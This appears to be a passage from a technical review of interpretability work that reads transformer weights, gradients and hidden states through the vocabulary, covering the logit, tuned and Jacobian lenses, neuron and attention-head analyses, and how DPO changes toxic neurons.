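The argument requires the model's output step to be a single matrix. GPT-2 meets this condition, but BERT, RoBERTa and T5 have a non-linear function before the output matrix. The layer matching still worked on BERT, which Dar and colleagues take as a sign that the non-linear function is not a serious obstacle.

The derivation also ignores biases and layer normalization. Dar and colleagues argue that normalization changes only the length of a vector. That is true of the division step, but layer normalization also subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change the vector's direction. Elhage and colleagues note that one can merge these steps into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling that varies with the input. They also note that one can treat biases as weights on an extra input that is always 1. *Beyond Components*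 (2025) uses this technique to analyse attention and feed-forward weights, biases included, in a single framework.

### Gradients

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) projected gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, onto the vocabulary in *Backward Lens*. For one prompt, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products, one per token. Each product combines the vector that entered the matrix with an error signal sent back from the output. A training step therefore changes feed-forward keys by adding or subtracting the hidden states the layer received, and changes values by subtracting error signals. At the output, the error signal is a weighted sum of token embeddings in which the correct token has a negative weight, so subtracting it pushes the values towards the correct token's embedding.

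Katz and colleagues saw this when they trained a small GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". The error signals projected to "Paris" in most layers, and sometimes to related words such as "Macron". Katz and colleagues could also skip the backward calculation and instead add a multiple of the target's embedding directly to one layer's values. On 1,000 test edits, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as well as established editing methods did, but it worked less well on paraphrases than one of them, ROME.

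This supports the reading of keys in a way the inverse argument cannot. If training builds keys out of hidden states, keys should be roughly as readable as hidden states. However, the analysis covers only single steps of plain gradient descent, and a full training run also changes the embeddings.

It may also explain the puzzle in the fine-tuning experiment. The matrices whose changes were readable all take the hidden state as input, so their changes are sums of hidden states from film reviews. Changes to feed-forward values and attention outputs come from the error signal. In a sentiment classifier, that signal starts at the classification layer, not at E, so it doesn't have to resemble any word's embedding.

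### Scoring every attention head

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched for heads systematically instead of picking them by hand. For each of 20 relations, such as country to capital, they counted how often a head's value-output table ranked the right target among the top tokens for each source. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they used the input embedding for the source and the output embedding for the target.

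The scores predicted what heads do on real text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correlated with the heads' actual outputs at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations, but only at about 0.45 for relations such as product to company. Elhelo and Geva then switched off up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on unrelated tasks held steady. Switching off random heads cut accuracy on capitals only to 95%. The effect was less specific for other relations. Switching off the heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") also cut accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

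Elhelo and Geva also found two flaws in ranking all the pairs in a table, as Dar and colleagues had done. Tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores regardless of the head, and a few source tokens can fill the list. They instead picked the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head amplifies most, and listed the top five targets for each. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs selected by the two methods overlapped by an average of 1%. GPT-4o found a pattern in the new lists for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and human judges agreed with it about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases. Heads in the early and last layers were harder to read. The method covers only the value-output matrix, so it does not test the query-key tables.

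### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to avoid splitting a head arbitrarily into 64 pieces. It writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with a direction to read from, a direction to write to, and a strength. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions, and all are unique up to sign unless two strengths are equal. In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected such directions onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting words. Elhelo and Geva object that this approach does not connect a head's inputs to its outputs.

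Later work builds on that connection. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs each pattern-detecting direction in a feed-forward layer with the direction it writes, and measures how much each pair contributes to GPT-2's predictions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds the tokens whose output embeddings lie closest to the whole space a head reads from or writes to, without choosing directions within it.

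Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, decomposed both attention matrices of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. They labelled the directions automatically from the texts that activate them, without using the vocabulary projection. In one head, a query direction responds to words about festivals and the matching key direction to months and holidays, so that "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting this pair's strength to zero weakened that attention. Many labels predicted very accurately which texts would activate a direction. However, the same labelling method also produces plausible descriptions of random directions, so Cho and colleagues do not treat this accuracy as proof that the directions are meaningful.

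## Tests of the vocabulary reading, 2023 to 2026

### Do all layers share the output's coordinates?

Like the 2022 papers, the logit lens assumes that every layer shares E's coordinates. How well it works depends heavily on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word.

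The readings can also be biased towards certain words, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, models of very different sizes, differ by 0.0068 bits.

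One source of this bias is visible in the formula for the model's final logits:

E norm(x + later updates)

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero, but nothing forces them to average zero. Belrose and colleagues therefore added a learned constant b. They also found that the way hidden states vary drifts steadily from layer to layer, so they added a learned matrix A that converts one layer's coordinates into those of the final layer:

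tuned lens(x) = softmax(E norm(A x + b))

They trained one A and one b per layer to match the model's final prediction, and left its weights unchanged. The resulting tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually.

For a value vector v, the corrected reading would be E A v. The constant b drops out because it is the same whatever the neuron adds. But b may account for most of the correction in early layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained a tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, A was close to the identity matrix, and without b the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The corrected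 reading would therefore barely change the word lists of early value vectors.

The tuned lens can also show an answer before the model has worked it out. Because the lens is trained to match the final prediction, it can use any clue to the answer in the hidden state. On a prompt that required Claude to identify Mars and then answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while "Mars" never ranked first.

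### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction based on cause and effect. Suppose we change the hidden state at one layer and position very slightly. The later layers pass the change on, and the final hidden states at that position and all later ones shift in proportion. A d × d matrix of rates, the Jacobian, describes this shift. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 text samples, which gives one matrix J per layer. The reading of a hidden state is then

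softmax(E norm(J x))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. The averaging is meant to separate what a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in a particular text.

This gives a precise account of what direct projection leaves out. If we count only the position where a neuron writes, J equals the identity matrix I plus the average response of the later layers. Per unit of its coefficient, a value v therefore changes the final logits, on average and before normalisation, by about

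E J v = E v + E (J − I) v

The 2022 reading keeps only the first term, the direct effect of v on the output. The second term is the effect of v through the later layers. It should be small when v is added near the end of the model and can be large when v is added near the start.

Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of E J, and a logit-lens vector, its row of E. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 over the next fifth or so of the layers and approaches 1 in the last few. So the direct reading of an early value vector is a poor guide to its average effect on the output. The Jacobian lens is no better in the first third, because its readings there are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or whether they hold such content and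 the lens fails to detect it.

Oskin suggests that a model might keep its computation away from the output directions because attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors already contained next-word predictions, averaging would mix the predictions together. In small GPT-2-style models, turning attention's value vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as turning them in a random direction. When Oskin applied the same rotation without averaging across positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. Feed-forward updates turn towards the output directions only in the last four of the twelve layers, where their angle to the final logits falls to about 55 degrees.

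### Do J-lens words take part in the computation?

Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the hidden state contained. Swapping the two amounts, with everything else unchanged, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

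On 50 such prompts, replacing the intermediate word with a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked substantially less often. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8", which is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8".

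These results support the basic idea of the 2022 papers, that directions tied to words have a function inside the model, but they also show its limits. A combination of up to about 25 J-lens vectors typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the hidden state, and the rest matters too. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed a question about a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black".

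An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium reported that the Jacobian lens failed. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher at every layer but one. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the Jacobian lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens through most of Claude's layers, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to not training it to anticipate the output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse on later tokens too, which is harder to explain because its average includes them. But the replication did not test for intermediate words that the model does not output, which are the main evidence for the method.

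*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested and which is public, provides a more thorough check. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens can partly read it. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, the reviewer repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and misspelled-word tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not, perhaps because of experimental error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related.

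The review also attributes most of the Jacobian lens's improvement to including later positions, because versions that consider only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to follow "Michael Jordan" immediately but may well appear a few words later. This suggests that the logit lens did worse in these tests mainly because it considers only the next word, and less because it uses the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues did find the single-position version better in earlier layers, but the tests may miss this because they count a word as found if it appears at any layer.

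In the replies to the review, one reader called the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. Another described a related technique that represents a model's computation on a single input as an exact linear map, instead of averaging approximate maps over many texts.

### Is the single neuron the right unit?

Gurnee and colleagues compared how strongly each feed-forward layer in Claude responds to different directions in the hidden state. The middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they amplified the value vectors of neurons in the preceding layer no more than random directions. Later layers thus seem to respond to word-like directions, but not to the particular directions in which single neurons write.

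Many researchers have turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked how much these features improve on the original neurons. They treated each neuron's coefficient as a feature and evaluated both kinds of feature on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten largest neuron coefficients for each token, and a model with random weights. The table gives their results for the middle layer of two models.

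| Model and test | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, automatic interpretation | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Gemma-2-2B, separating linked concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse probing | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, automatic interpretation | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
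| Llama-3.1-8B, separating linked concepts | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.219 | 0.053 |

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a property, such as sentiment, from the features. In automatic interpretation, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict when the feature is active on new text. The third test checks whether separate features carry concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

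Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders offer only a limited advantage, but comparison with the random model makes this less clear. In sparse probing, the random model comes within 0.05 of every other method's average, so the test hardly distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, let alone neurons from autoencoders. In automatic interpretation, Gemma's neurons score only about 30% of the way from the random model to the autoencoder, and Llama's about 60%. Autoencoders score about four times as high at separating linked concepts, although Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are unstable.

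Keeping only ten neurons brings their automatic interpretation score close to the autoencoder's, but those ten account for 16% of the variance in the output of Gemma's layer, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. The neurons do better than the autoencoder on absorption, a test of whether a method splits one simple concept across several features. In Gemma, they score 0.000 and the autoencoder scores 0.087, where 0 is best.

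One of the paper's authors also judged 50 features of each kind from Gemma by reading the ten texts that activated each most strongly. Eight neurons and nine autoencoder features represented a concept, while 36 neurons and 35 autoencoder features had no clear pattern. The annotator was not told where each feature came from, but identified 86% of the plain neurons by the size and spread of their activations, so the comparison was not truly blind. Because the comparison used activating texts instead of word lists, it tests whether neurons are good units but not whether E describes them well.

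### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

A neuron may be hard to read because it combines several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that separates these concepts using only the model's weights. ROTATE relies on the kurtosis of vocabulary scores, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. An earlier study had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each encode one clear concept. Their median kurtosis was higher than the kurtosis of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo.

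ROTATE searches for directions with high kurtosis close to a neuron's weight vector w:

1. It reflects w to get a new vector v of the same length.
2. It adjusts the reflection by gradient descent, rewarding high kurtosis in the scores E v and penalising any difference in direction between v and w.
3. It saves the result as a "vocabulary channel" and masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds something else.
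4. It repeats this 50 times for each weight vector.

A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the penalty in step 2 ties a channel to its neuron. Without the penalty, the search could find readable words unrelated to w. The method therefore needs evidence from the running model.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron in these models has two input vectors, whose responses the model multiplies together, and the tests used the one that controls whether the neuron fires. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that best matched it, then wrote new texts, some that fit the description and some that did not. For 46% to 71% of the channels, the neuron responded significantly more to the texts that fit. The share was 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders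 and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

Removing a channel from the input vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel, and barely changed it on others. To test the output vector, the researchers inserted it into an artificial prompt and had the model put it into words. Removing a channel from the vector cut that channel's words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel slightly increased them. Because the prompt was artificial, this test does not measure the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

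The most informative comparison for the 2022 method is with a simpler procedure that repeatedly takes the top tokens of the direct projection and masks them. This procedure did no better than chance on Gemma, so reading further down a neuron's word list is evidently not enough to recover its other concepts.

Channels also helped to describe whole neurons. On texts that activated a Llama neuron moderately, a language model judge chose the channel-based description over one from a leading activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, ROTATE's descriptions nearly tied with those from a method that combines activating texts and direct projection. So direct projection still helps to describe a neuron's strongest activations but misses much of what the neuron does at other times.

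Avrahamy and colleagues picked layers where they expected the weights to line up with the vocabulary, which favours the method somewhat. In Llama, these were middle and upper layers. In Gemma, they could include layer 4, because Gemma uses the same matrix, E, for input and output, so early layers that still work with input embeddings also work in E's coordinates.

### Neurons that suppress words or change confidence

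The 2022 promotion test had already shown strong suppression in the last layers. In 2023, Voita and colleagues' *Neurons in Large Language Models* reported suppression in the early layers too. Many early neurons in the OPT models respond to one particular token or short phrase. These neurons promote likely next tokens and remove information about the token that activated them.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, from 2024, sorted neurons by the shape of their vocabulary scores. Prediction neurons give a few tokens very high scores, and suppression neurons give a few tokens very low ones. Prediction neurons become common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. A suppression neuron's effect shows in its lowest-scoring tokens, so a list of only the highest-scoring tokens would miss it.

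For some neurons, neither the top nor the bottom of the ranked word list shows what the neuron does. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, from 2024, Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which have large value vectors that E maps close to zero, so E v is small. These neurons affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its length. Suppose a hidden state has length 3, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 that E maps to zero. The total length is now 5, so the normalisation shrinks every logit by 40%. This changes the words' probabilities but not their ranking, and the model becomes less confident.

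Avrahamy and colleagues note that in newer models whose neurons have two input vectors, one vector controls whether the neuron fires and the other sets the sign of its activation. The same neuron can therefore promote its words in one text and suppress them in another, so the researchers write separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

### Toxic value vectors after preference training

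Alignment researchers have used vocabulary projection to study what safety training changes inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2 medium's hidden states, then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Many of these value vectors gave curses and insults when projected onto the vocabulary.

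Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. The model became less toxic, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere in the model had shifted the hidden states so that they activated the toxic neurons less. Scaling up the keys of a few of these neurons made the model toxic again. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass its toxic neurons without removing them, which may help explain why such training is easy to undo.

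Yang and colleagues (2024) agree that DPO dampens toxic neurons but dispute how much this matters. Across GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, those neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes in activation spread over the other feed-forward neurons, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction while others wrote more against it. Most of these neurons would not stand out in a search for toxic word lists. Editing activations directly to imitate these activation changes reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without changing any weights.
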